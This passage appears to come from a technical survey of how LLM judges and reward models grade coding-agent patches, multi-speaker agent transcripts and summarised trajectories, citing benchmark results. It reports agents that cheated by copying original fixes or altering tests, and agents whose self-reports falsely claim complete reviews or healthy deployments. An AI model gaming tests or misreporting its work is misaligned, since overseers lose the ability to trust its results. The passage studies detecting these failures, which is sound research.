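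The Agentic Rubrics comparison changes two things at once, adding a checklist and using the repository to write it. The baseline scores, 37.1% on Qwen3-32B's patches and 50.2% on Qwen3-Coder's, come from a model that judged each patch directly, without a checklist. With checklists written without access to the repository, the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points, to about 36.6% and 52.8%. The repository therefore accounts for the whole gain on Qwen3-32B's patches, but the checklist itself contributed more on Qwen3-Coder's. The direct judge was already useful, since choosing patches at random would have solved only 22.6% and 39.6%.

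Dockerless leads the best open verifier by 14.3 points, 2.7 of which come from its questions. The rest probably comes from its training and the reference patch, which the open verifiers don't use. GPT-5.4, prompted as a judge, scored 75.9. On problems in other programming languages, Dockerless scored 72.1, still ahead of every other verifier in the comparison.

These AUC figures can't be compared with those for SWE-RM. The same older verifier, from SWE-Gym, scored between 72 and 78 in Shum and colleagues' tests but 61 in Zeng, Shi and colleagues' tests. Both used problems from SWE-bench Verified, so the choice of runs evidently has a large effect on AUC.

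Searching can also help a verifier recognize a correct patch that looks unusual. One patch for the plotting library Matplotlib passes the tests, but it puts the fix in a single expression where the reference uses an extra variable. The DeepSWE verifier scored it 0.035 out of 1. Dockerless checked that the fix covered both axes of the plot and scored it 0.996.

### When to run the tests

Running a project's tests is still the better choice when they are good and run reliably. The labels in these experiments come from tests, so even a verifier with 93% accuracy disagrees with the tests on 7% of patches. Tests also check some behaviour that a verifier can only guess from reading the code. Ugare and Chandra found that their verifier sometimes inferred the behaviour of an outside library from its function names because the source code wasn't available.

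Tests aren't especially slow, either. Xu and colleagues measured an average of 50 seconds per problem for tests and less than a second for R4P, but the difference hardly matters in reinforcement learning. Each run in the Dockerless experiments took about 2,300 seconds, and the slowest scoring method, Dockerless itself, added only 180 seconds.

Setting up the tests is the harder part. Every repository needs an environment with the right libraries, and many have no suitable tests. In a survey of popular Python projects, Xu and colleagues found tests for only 28% of otherwise suitable changes. Verifiers that don't run code are most useful for changes without tests. An agent trained with Dockerless solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 62.4% when it was trained with tests. But the agent already solved 60.6% before this stage of training, so there was little room for the two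 results to differ.

Selecting patches with bad tests can be worse than using no tests. When Raghavendra and colleagues had an agent write tests for each problem, selecting patches by those tests solved 33.6% and 49.0% of problems, less than the model that only read the patches. Official tests also have gaps. Among patches that passed them but scored poorly on the checklist, GPT-5 classed 54% of the checklist's objections as useful, often because the patch missed an edge case, and 46% as unhelpful, for example because they required one particular fix.

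Agents can also learn to cheat tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes agents that looked up the original fix online or altered the tests. Checking task quality and monitoring the agents' behaviour cut the rate of problems solved by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56%. A grader that reads only the final diff would miss a fix copied from the internet, because the copied patch is correct.

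For the booking patch, an existing test that opens the search page with a blank date would reveal the crash. Without such a test, the developer needs a verifier that searches for every use of `parse_day`.

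## Judging transcripts with several speakers

To judge a code change, a grader has to determine whether it contains a mistake. In a transcript with several speakers, the grader often also has to determine who made the mistake. Training on chat does little to teach a grader this, because a chat has one user and one assistant, and only the assistant's messages are judged.

Tests of judges often have the same limit. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 judges pairs of long conversations and asked them to pick the better conversation and name the faulty turn. But every turn consists of one user message and one assistant message, and the fault is always the assistant's. In a meeting or a team of agents, speakers quote and correct one another and hand over work, and there may be no user.

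### How flattening moves the blame

Suppose the booking system now has two agents, a planner that talks to the user and a caller that phones the front desk. The last column of the table shows an easy way to fit their transcript into a chat template. The system's agents become the assistant, and everyone else becomes the user.

| Line | Speaker | Content | Role after flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
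| 1 | User | asks for a room on 12 March | user |
| 2 | Planner | tells the caller to book a room for 12 March | assistant |
| 3 | Caller | asks the clerk for a room on 12 March | assistant |
| 4 | Clerk | says that 21 March would work | user |
| 5 | Caller | accepts | assistant |
| 6 | Planner | tells the user that the room is booked | assistant |

The caller makes the mistake in line 5. After the program merges neighbouring messages with the same role, the roles alternate correctly and the template raises no error. But the user now seems to have asked for the 12th and then suggested the 21st, so the assistant appears to have been right to accept. A grader that still detected a problem couldn't attribute it to the caller rather than the planner, which had passed on the correct date.

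Keeping speaker labels in the text avoids this loss. In *MP-Bench*, Shih, Kuan and colleagues (2026) generated discussions among three people and asked questions such as who disagreed with Jack. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 87.5% of the questions correctly when the text had labels like "Speaker 1", and 4.8% when it didn't. The second figure is low largely because the team kept only questions that a language model couldn't answer from unlabelled text.

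They also found that when the model had to say which speaker in a dispute was right, 75% of its answers passed as logically consistent without speaker labels, compared with 89% with them. This is worrying for anyone who relies on a judge's written reasons, because it makes a sensible verdict weak evidence that the judge knew who said what. Asking the model to check itself may not help much. In *BEARING* (2026), a model worked out who was being addressed in recorded meetings and then rated its own answers. The ratings had an AUC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

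### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution means reading the log of a failed run and naming the agent and the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this task, Who&When, with 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The remaining system, Magentic-One, is hand-built, and its logs have 5 to 130 steps.

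The benchmark counts a mistake as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would turn the failure into a success. If Δ(i, t) is 1 for a decisive mistake by agent i at step t and 0 otherwise, the label is the earliest such mistake:

(i\*, t\*) = the pair with the smallest t for which Δ(i, t) = 1

In the booking transcript, that is line 5, assuming the clerk was free to offer another date. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labeling. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

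Zhang and colleagues presented the logs to the judge in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and step at fault. In the step-by-step method, it reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In the binary search method, it chooses which half of the log contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent when it wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

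| Method | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log at once was clearly best for naming the agent. This is easier than naming the step because there are fewer agents than steps, and in Magentic-One the web-browsing agent made more of the decisive mistakes than any other. All three methods did worse than random choice at naming the step on the short logs. Providing the correct answer raised accuracy on those logs to 25.5% for the step-by-step method and 24.0% for binary search.

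Zhang and colleagues conclude that reading in small portions helps a judge find the exact step. The evidence for this on the long logs is thin, because there are only about 58 of them and the gap between 3.5% and 8.8% is about three logs. If a prediction within five steps counts as correct, the all-at-once judge did better than the step-by-step judge, scoring 43.1% against 33.6%. Letting the all-at-once judge pick the agent and then checking only that agent's steps found the exact step 12.3% of the time, but used almost nine times as many tokens as the all-at-once method.

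The methods rank differently with newer models. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on all 184 logs with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Binary search found the step in 31.5% to 37.5% of logs, ahead of the step-by-step method (22.3% to 27.2%) and the all-at-once method (14.7% to 17.9%). With GPT-4o, binary search had found it in 14% to 19% across the two sets of logs. For naming the agent, the all-at-once method stayed at about 62%, though binary search was slightly better with Qwen3.8-Max.

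Deng and colleagues' method does better still, getting 48.9% to 52.7% of steps and 68.5% to 72.3% of agents right. It first has a model record which steps use the output of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one log, a web agent fetches a table of film rankings, another agent leaves out one film when it compares two lists, and a later step prints the wrong count. Following these links shows that the table was complete, so the fault lies with the comparison. A plain list of messages contains the same information, but the judge has to work out who relied on whom.

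### Failures with several defensible causes

Even a perfect judge might not match these labels, because experts often disagree about the cause. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 logs from similar systems. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. For example, one expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to write code.

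The benchmark therefore ranks the steps by how many experts marked them and compares the judge's ranking with that. Its measure, nDCG, gives more weight to the top ranks:

DCG = sum over ranks k of (share of experts who marked the step at rank k) / log₂(k + 1)

Dividing by the DCG of the ideal ranking gives nDCG. Suppose all three experts blame line 5 of the booking transcript, two also blame the planner in line 6 for not checking the date, and one blames the speaker in line 2 for not asking the caller to confirm it. A judge that lists line 6 and then line 5 gets a DCG of 1.30 out of a possible 1.59, which is an nDCG of 0.82. Under Who&When's rule, naming line 6 would score zero.

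Judges look much better by this measure. Each model read every log three times, seeing the whole log at once, and the benchmark combined its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on the logs of the hand-built system, compared with 0.24 for random rankings, and 0.80 on the shorter logs, compared with 0.42 for random rankings. Combining answers from three different models usually worked better than combining three answers from one model.

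The paper goes too far in concluding that earlier findings of poor performance came from the benchmarks, not from a lack of ability in the models. Its new measure gives credit for near misses and its models are newer, so the scores can't be compared with GPT-4o's on Who&When. Deng and colleagues' results show that better models and methods also raise accuracy under the strict rule. Some of the lone marks are probably errors that a discussion among the experts would have removed, rather than valid second opinions. But the disagreement does show that a single label is too strict, especially for deciding which of several agents deserves a penalty.

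### Labels that a judge can guess

Another way to get clearer labels is to cause the failures deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro, a successor to the original benchmark, was built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 runs that failed as a result. All three ways of presenting the log do far better on it than on the original. In Deng and colleagues' tests, these methods identified the exact step in 64% to 72% of the text logs.

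Inserted errors can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested how well simple programs could predict the labels of Who&When Pro and two other benchmarks, Aegis and AFTraj, without comparing one step with another. On 311 Who&When Pro runs of an agent that plays text games, a word-based classifier applied to each step separately found every inserted error, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8%. A simpler rule, picking the last step with any written reasoning, was right in 99.7% of these runs because the agent's steps after the insertion had no reasoning.

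Judges trained on these labels scored 99.7% or more, but they had learned to rely on where the reasoning stops. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained judges lost 31 to 99 points, while two prompted judges lost at most 9. The cue is therefore mainly a danger for developers who train graders on such data. The prompted judges' high scores may still be deserved, since some inserted errors may be obvious to anyone who reads the step carefully. The test used a single agent, so it provides little evidence about how well judges tell speakers apart.

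Aegis is closer to that problem because its task is to identify which speakers in a conversation were at fault. On the benchmark's micro-F1 measure, which gives partial credit for each correctly named speaker, blaming everyone scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. The gap is larger for the share of conversations with exactly the right set of names, at 1.5% for blaming everyone and 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

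Part of GPT-4.1's low score came from how names were written. In 417 places, the labels contained a name that matched no speaker in the list, and 275 of these differed from a listed name only in capital letters or surrounding spaces. Fixing them raised GPT-4.1's micro-F1 to 67.3%. When speakers are scored by name, cleaning up the names first helps avoid such mismatches.

On AFTraj, which mixes inserted and natural failures, a classifier that read only the words of the current turn matched GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. The classifier scored higher on inserted errors (65.7% to 48.1%) but much lower on natural ones (20.0% to 54.5%). Natural failures deserve a separate score because they are the kind a deployed grader will have to judge. The audit did not cover the original Who&When, whose failures are all natural.

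### Conversations between people

Recorded conversations between people also differ from chat because neither speaker is an assistant. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 1,636 conversations between pairs of strangers, most about half an hour long. The researchers scored each conversation's success from the speakers' survey answers. Three of the four judges could take audio or a transcript, and the fourth could take only a transcript.

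When the judges rated conversations one at a time, their scores correlated only weakly with the speakers' own. Using audio instead of transcripts raised Phi-4's correlation from 0.21 to 0.32, the highest of any judge, but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's from 0.24 to 0.09.

Showing two conversations together made some judges much worse. When Qwen2.5-Omni rated transcripts separately, it gave the better conversation a higher score in 94.3% of pairs that matched a very successful conversation with a very unsuccessful one. When it read both transcripts together, it chose correctly in 55.0%, largely because it tended to pick whichever came first. Qwen3.5-27B did about equally well both ways, with 90.3% and 91.0%, so pairwise judging doesn't necessarily cause this problem. On more typical pairs, every judge's accuracy was below 70%, and always choosing the longer conversation was correct 61.3% of the time.

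The length cue reversed in a second dataset of 200 phone calls about flight bookings, where the caller spoke to a person or to one of four AI systems. Choosing the shorter call agreed with the human verdict on task success in 65.0% of pairs. The best judge reached 64.7%, and individual people agreed with the other raters 84.2% of the time. A grader that learned to reward length from conversations between strangers, who talk for longer when they enjoy it, would be misled by booking calls, which a good agent finishes quickly.

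### Scalar graders

No published study seems to have tested whether scalar graders trained on chat can score transcripts with more than two speakers. In the closest work, *MASPRM*, Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025) trained new scalar process reward models on the messages of small teams of agents that solved mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The input lists the speaker, text and recipient of each message, along with the agent whose turn it is. On four datasets, searching for an answer with the scores as a guide worked 2.2 to 5.5 percentage points better when the grader received the whole transcript than when it received only the messages to and from the acting agent. A scalar grader can therefore use other speakers' messages if it has been trained on such transcripts, but the result doesn't show how a chat-trained grader would score them.

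A numerical score can also help find the faulty step without a trained grader. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compared how probable a step is under a model after reinforcement learning and under the same model before it. For each token, the score is proportional to

log( probability after training / probability before training )

On Who&When, these scores came close to the step accuracy of a method trained specifically for failure attribution.

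The results for prompted judges only partly carry over to scalar graders. Information lost in flattening is unavailable to every grader. But a scalar grader may score a run correctly even when a judge fails to name the right step, because it can mark down a bad run without locating the mistake. Who&When and Who&When Pro contain only failed runs, so they can't test whether a grader can tell failure from success. AFTraj comes closer, because its task is to decide after each turn whether a failure has occurred so far. The preference for whichever conversation comes first doesn't affect a grader that scores each transcript separately.

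A developer could test a scalar grader by changing one speaker name. If the user, not the clerk, says in line 4 that 21 March would work, booking that date is correct, and the grader should give the transcript a clearly higher score. If the score hardly changes, the grader is not using the speaker names. In the flattened version, the two transcripts are identical, so no grader could pass the test.

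## Judging from a summary instead of the full record

Shortening a run before a grader reads it can remove anything, including the mistake the grader needs to catch. Developers often have little choice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Parsing the Stream*, studied twelve agent sessions with a median length of about 6 million tokens, more than any model they used could read at once. Cost is another reason to shorten runs. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* reports on an agent that investigates cloud incidents in hundreds of runs a day, and its developers want to re-evaluate those runs whenever they change the prompt. Long runs also contain a lot of repetition, and judges tend to do worse on long inputs.

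Some teams don't shorten the record. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) selects training runs with a prompt that requires the reviewing model to read the entire conversation and forbids it to rely on excerpts, keyword counts or programmatic summaries.

### Three ways to shorten a run

The simplest way to shorten a record is to trim it by rule. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) describes observation masking, which keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions but replaces older tool outputs with a note that some lines are missing. It is meant to keep an agent's own context short, but a developer could prepare a judge's input the same way. Trimming can't add false statements, but it may well delete a line the judge needs.

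Another model can also write the summary. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses summaries with four fields: the goal, what the agent looked at, what it edited and the overall path it took. The prompt restricts the summarizing model to describing visible actions, without inferring whether they were correct. Summaries given to a judge need the same rule. If a summary includes the claim that the agent booked the right room, the judge will probably just repeat the summarizer's verdict.

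Finally, a grader can read the agent's own report, usually its last message. This takes no extra work because the report already exists, but the agent being graded wrote it.

### When two runs become the same text

If a faulty run and a clean run compress to the same text, like the two room bookings whose summaries left out the date, no judge of that text can tell them apart. Paired discrimination makes the limit exact. If c(run) is the compressed text, then

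paired discrimination = average over pairs of [ P(flag | c(faulty run)) − P(flag | c(clean run)) ]

Every pair with identical texts contributes zero and every other pair contributes at most 1, so if a share s of the pairs have identical texts after compression, the result can't exceed 1 − s. Only a judge with other evidence, such as the calendar itself, can do better.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives an example of two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. In one, the agent searches the project and reads the relevant file. In the other, it answers from memory without opening anything. The two answers are identical, but the second was right by luck and would have been wrong if the code had changed.

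*trajectory-judge* measures the effect with 400 simulated support-desk runs. A script produced 100 clean runs, and a program made 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types, by changing a single step in a clean run, so the labels are exact. Four of the fault types, or 200 runs, leave the final reply unchanged. In one of these, the refund is for the wrong amount, but the reply still states the right one.

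A 14-billion-parameter judge that received only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults of these four types, but it flagged the matching clean runs exactly as often, so its paired discrimination was zero. When the same model could read every step and had to check each one, it caught all of these faults with no false alarms.

The reply-only judge's recall (the share of faulty runs it flagged) depended mostly on whether the faults were in refund cases. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund but only 10 of the other 66 clean runs. The two fault types that can occur only in refund cases therefore had the highest recall. In the October rerun, recall for the four fault types fell to between 20% and 26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero.

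Sorting the faults by severity doesn't fix this. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or escalation and 45% of the rest. Subtracting the flag rates for the matching clean runs reduces these figures to 39 and 5 percentage points. The judge's paired discrimination over all 251 pairs was 0.16, and it could not have exceeded 0.40 because 151 of the pairs had identical inputs.

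The step-checking judge also had different instructions, so a second experiment varied the input and the instructions separately. The table shows paired discrimination on the faults that left the reply unchanged.

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Received only the request and reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Received every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Without the steps, no instruction helped. With them, the instruction still made a large difference.

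These results come from one simulated environment and small local models. The judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, almost half of the judge's flags would be false.

Real faults may also differ from inserted ones. When a model ran the support desk itself for 60 cases, a rule-based check found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these and 18 of the 47 others. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. In the seven faulty runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution. Faults of this kind change the reply, so a judge can sometimes detect them without the record, and a judge with the record can still miss them.

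Other studies found that judges make poor use of the record. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), judges took long sequences of calls as evidence that the agent had finished, even if none of the calls changed anything. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.394, worse than guessing. It rose only to 0.537 with a checklist explaining that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires a change. In *MARO* (2026), identical answers received different scores when only their traces differed. The paper recommends also scoring the answers without any trace, to show how much the trace affects the score.

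### Rating the report instead of the work

A grader learns whatever its labels measure. If people rate summaries without checking them against the runs, they can only respond to what is on the page, such as clarity, apparent thoroughness and confidence. A grader trained on these ratings will predict how good the writing is. Labels based on the outcome, such as whether the right room was booked, would be better, but the grader could still use only the differences between runs that appear in their summaries.

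Agents' reports on their own work are often wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and used the tool calls to check which files they had read. A file counted as read if the agent had read even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The five tasks were designed to be demanding, so the rates would probably be lower for everyday work.

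Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. A grader that reads only the reports can't distinguish a true claim of completeness from a false one, and it may well give the honest admission the lowest score. In reinforcement learning, such scoring would teach the agent to hide gaps. Smyth and colleagues consider this a possible cause of the false claims but didn't test it.

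Reports to real users have similar problems. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Many of these claims appear alongside genuine work. For example, one agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had passed on an older version of the program.

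With the record available, a model can find most of these claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report and the run that preceded it. When they asked only for unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its objections were right. A detector built on the same model, with a list of typical discrepancies to check, found 87.0%, and 90.9% of its objections were right. The detector and the people who labelled the claims may miss some of the same errors, but the gain again suggests that a judge needs instructions on what to compare.

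Yang and colleagues also propose a test for whether a grader is judging the writing instead of the work. The developer writes three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. A grader that judges the work should give all three the same score, so if the overstated report scores highest, the grader is rewarding the writing.

### Summaries by another model

A separate summarizer isn't defending its own work, but it still makes mistakes. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of turning an agent's run into a structured report. For each step, the report lists which parts of the user's request the agent treated as settled and what evidence it had. In the direct method, a small Gemini model wrote the whole report at once. In the other, the same model went through the run step by step and had to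 cite a place in the log for every entry, and a program deleted entries with invalid citations.

A person wrote reference reports for 32 runs. The score is the share of reference entries that the model's report reproduced correctly. On average, the direct method scored 0.061 and the step-by-step method scored 0.816. The table shows scores for one of the three agents, the only one with runs longer than 30 steps.

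| Steps in the run | Direct report | Step-by-step report |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 11–30 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| 31 or more | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The direct reports got worse as the runs grew, but each row has only three to five runs, and the scores were very low even for short runs. The measure is also strict. A single wrong label or citation makes an entry count as wrong, so the result doesn't mean that 94% of the sentences were false. When the model wrote ordinary prose summaries instead, people accepted 11 of 23 as faithful to the run. They accepted all 32 summaries based on the step-by-step reports.

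In 99 of 548 runs, the model failed in all 20 attempts to produce a prose summary from the raw log, partly because some logs exceeded its input limit.

A judge without the log gave 83% of the direct summaries a positive overall rating, while people gave one to only 22%. The judge did much better when it could compare a summary with the step-by-step report, flagging 14 of the 16 summaries that people had found unfaithful.

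Stronger summarizers make fewer mistakes, but they seem to lose the same kind of information as weaker ones. *SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) had 14 models summarize computer incidents from logs of about 56,000 entries each. The best models reconstructed the overall story well but were weaker on the detailed sequence of events and the evidence for their claims, which a judge needs most.

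### Trimming to a fixed budget

LiteTrajEval, the system in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, avoids these errors by using fixed rules to compress a run to 50,000 characters. It works as follows:

1. The program converts the log into a standard form with the task, the final answer and a list of steps. Each step has an input, an output and a status.
2. Rules set the status to "ok", "warning" or "error" according to the output. A language model wrote these rules beforehand from examples of past outputs.
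3. The program rewrites structured outputs such as JSON in a more compact notation.
4. It replaces text that repeats an earlier output with a reference to that output.
5. If the run is still too long, it shortens the outputs, starting with the longest "ok" outputs. It shortens warnings only if that isn't enough, and errors last. Each status has a minimum length, which is highest for errors.
6. Within a shortened output, it keeps the passages most similar to the task and the step's input, and avoids passages that repeat one another.

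Suppose there is room for 10,000 characters of output, and a run has two "ok" outputs of 9,000 and 4,000 characters and an error message of 3,000. The program first cuts the longest output to 4,000, which leaves 11,000 in total. It then cuts both "ok" outputs to 3,500 and leaves the error message whole.

One language model then reads the result, along with hints about suspicious steps, and identifies the steps where the run went wrong. The table compares LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, a method that makes several model calls per run. Both used GPT-5-mini. The 73 runs come from Magentic-One and a simulated shop, and people had marked the failures in each.

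| | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One: failures located within three steps (%) | 45.4 | 83.1 |
| Shop: failures located within three steps (%) | 59.2 | 82.1 |
| Cost of all 73 runs | $2.46 | $0.42 |
| Time for all 73 runs (seconds) | 15,990 | 1,840 |

The savings are clear, but the accuracy figures need some caution. All 73 runs had failed, so the experiment can't show how often LiteTrajEval would find fault with a successful run. The scoring also doesn't penalize wrong guesses, and in the one published comparison LiteTrajEval named three steps while AgentRx named one. The experiment didn't test the same judge on uncompressed runs, so it can't show how much compression reduced accuracy. The shop runs averaged only 35,870 characters, and many would have fit within the budget without compression.

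The order of the cuts works poorly for mistakes that cause no error message. The rules alone flagged something suspicious in 56.8% of the failed Magentic-One runs and 31.0% of the failed shop runs. In the other failed runs, every output counted as "ok", so the decisive one had no special protection from being cut. In the meeting room example, the wrong date would survive in the input of the booking call, but the program might cut the user's change of date if it were buried in a long calendar output.

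### When a shorter input helps

A judge that gets lost in a long run may do better with a good summary, even one that omits something. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment gives this some support. They asked two Claude models 70 questions about the experiment's twelve sessions, such as which files the agent had touched. The models received each session in one of three renderings. The raw tail was the last 100,000 characters of the log. The flat log condensed the whole run to fit the same limit. The compiled view was a short page on which a program filled in the goal, the current action, running counts, files and key facts.

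| | Raw tail | Flat log | Compiled view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy, Haiku 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Input tokens, Sonnet 5 | 779,000 | 479,000 | 57,000 |

The smaller model with the compiled view was far more accurate than the larger one with the raw tail, and it cost $0.08 instead of $2.37. Much of the difference in accuracy was due to missing information, since the end of a log isn't enough to list all the files. The raw tail was enough to identify the user's latest request 83% of the time, since that request is usually near the end.

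However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed the questions and the view together, and the view displays the answers under their own headings. A simple program could have answered every question from the same data. The result shows that a summary works well for questions its designer expected, but a judge also has to notice unexpected faults.

In a related experiment by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, agents had to add up numbers from 120 files, each of which named the next. They succeeded in 8 of 30 runs with their full history and in all 30 with a view that included a running total. The researchers then had them alternately add and subtract, which made the running total useless. With 60 files, the agents succeeded in 3 of 10 runs with the view and 6 of 10 with the full history. These samples are small, and the agents were doing a task rather than judging one, but a judge could run into the same problem.

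*What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, in training, short feedback tied to particular actions helped agents more than longer context did.

Compression helps a judge only if the judge improves enough on the pairs that still differ to make up for the pairs that become identical. Suppose a judge reaches a paired discrimination of 0.60 on full runs, and compression makes 20% of the pairs identical. The judge then has to reach 0.75 on the remaining 80% to match its original score, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. If it already scores 0.85 on full runs, compression can only lower its score, because even a perfect result on the remaining pairs would give 0.80.

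### What a summary has to keep

A summary should keep the full list of tool calls, in order and with exact arguments. A judge can notice a skipped eligibility check only if it knows that the list is complete. Arguments need to be exact because a wrong one often looks normal. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), wrong but valid arguments caused the agent to fail two thirds of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. In the same study, judges that compared only the answer with a description of the task underestimated a large effect by a factor of five to nine.

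The summary also has to keep the user's constraints, including any later changes to them. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which has a model compress each step for error diagnosis, requires constraints and plans to be kept at every level of compression. The details to keep in its prompt also include error messages, status codes and signs that an output was cut off.

The summary should include any output that supports a claim in the final reply. Yang and colleagues recommend stating which version of the work was checked, under what conditions, and what remains unchecked. One agent, for example, turned "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." into "All clean", although the original output doesn't rule out errors. A judge who saw that output beside the claim could have noticed this.

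For everything else, *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) sensibly recommends that a program keep a field unchanged when in doubt. Otherwise, the program can summarize the field, replace it with a pointer to the stored original or drop it. A pointer is useful only if the judge can open it. The summary should also state what it leaves out, so that the judge doesn't mistake a missing output for a missing action.

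A usable summary can be short. For the room booking, it could read: "Request: room on 12 March, no later changes. All calls: book_room(room=4, date=2026-03-21), ok. Reply: the room is booked."

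## Detecting inputs the grader was not trained for

A summary can keep every call and constraint and still be a kind of text that most graders never saw in training. Several kinds of detector now exist for such inputs, but most measure whether an input is unlike the grader's training data rather than whether the grader's verdict is likely to be wrong, which is what developers usually want to know.

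In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 pairs, half are chat answers and half are tool logs. A detector flags all the logs and nothing else.

| | Grader right | Grader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers, not flagged | 450 | 50 |
| Tool logs, flagged | 330 | 170 |

The detector identifies unfamiliar inputs perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but its AUC for identifying wrong verdicts is only about 0.67, because it flags 42% of the right verdicts as well as 77% of the wrong ones. A developer who discards every flagged verdict avoids 170 errors but loses 330 correct verdicts. Discarding them is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict does about twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

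The detector also adds nothing here, since the developer already knew which inputs were logs. It would be more useful for formats the developer doesn't expect, for example when users paste logs into a chat. For a known format, the harder task is to find the 170 wrong verdicts among the 500.

### Five detectors

In the table, r is a grader's score and z is the grader's internal state at the last token, a long list of numbers called features.

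| Detector | What it computes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | −log( e^r₁ + e^r₂ ) for the two items in a pair | the grader's scores |
| Mahalanobis distance | √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ) | the features, and familiar examples to estimate their mean μ and covariance Σ |
| Ensemble disagreement | standard deviation of r across K graders | several graders |
| Trained classifier | sigmoid( wᵀz ), the probability that the input is unfamiliar | the features, with familiar and unfamiliar examples to learn the weights w |
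| Support | whether every token of the response is reasonably probable | a language model fitted to the grader's training text |

The energy score comes from ordinary classifiers, where the sum runs over the scores of all classes. It is the easiest to use, but it suits graders poorly. Scores of 3 and 1 give an energy of −3.13, and scores of 103 and 101 give −103.13, even though the pairwise training loss is the same for both. It can also flag a familiar prompt just because both answers are bad.

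Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the average for familiar inputs, relative to how much familiar inputs vary in that direction. If familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 5 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a deviation of 2 counts as 0.4 in the first and 4 in the second. Computing the distance requires access to the grader's internals and a sample of familiar inputs, which can be hard to get because many developers don't release their training data.

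To measure disagreement in an ensemble, the graders' scores need to be on a common scale, or the arbitrary constants in them will look like disagreement. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) rescale each grader's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before comparing them.

### Translated prompts and responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of a grader on shifted inputs. They used a small public grader on pairs of English summaries, then translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages. The last column is the share of translated pairs that the energy score fails to flag when its threshold wrongly flags 5% of the English pairs.

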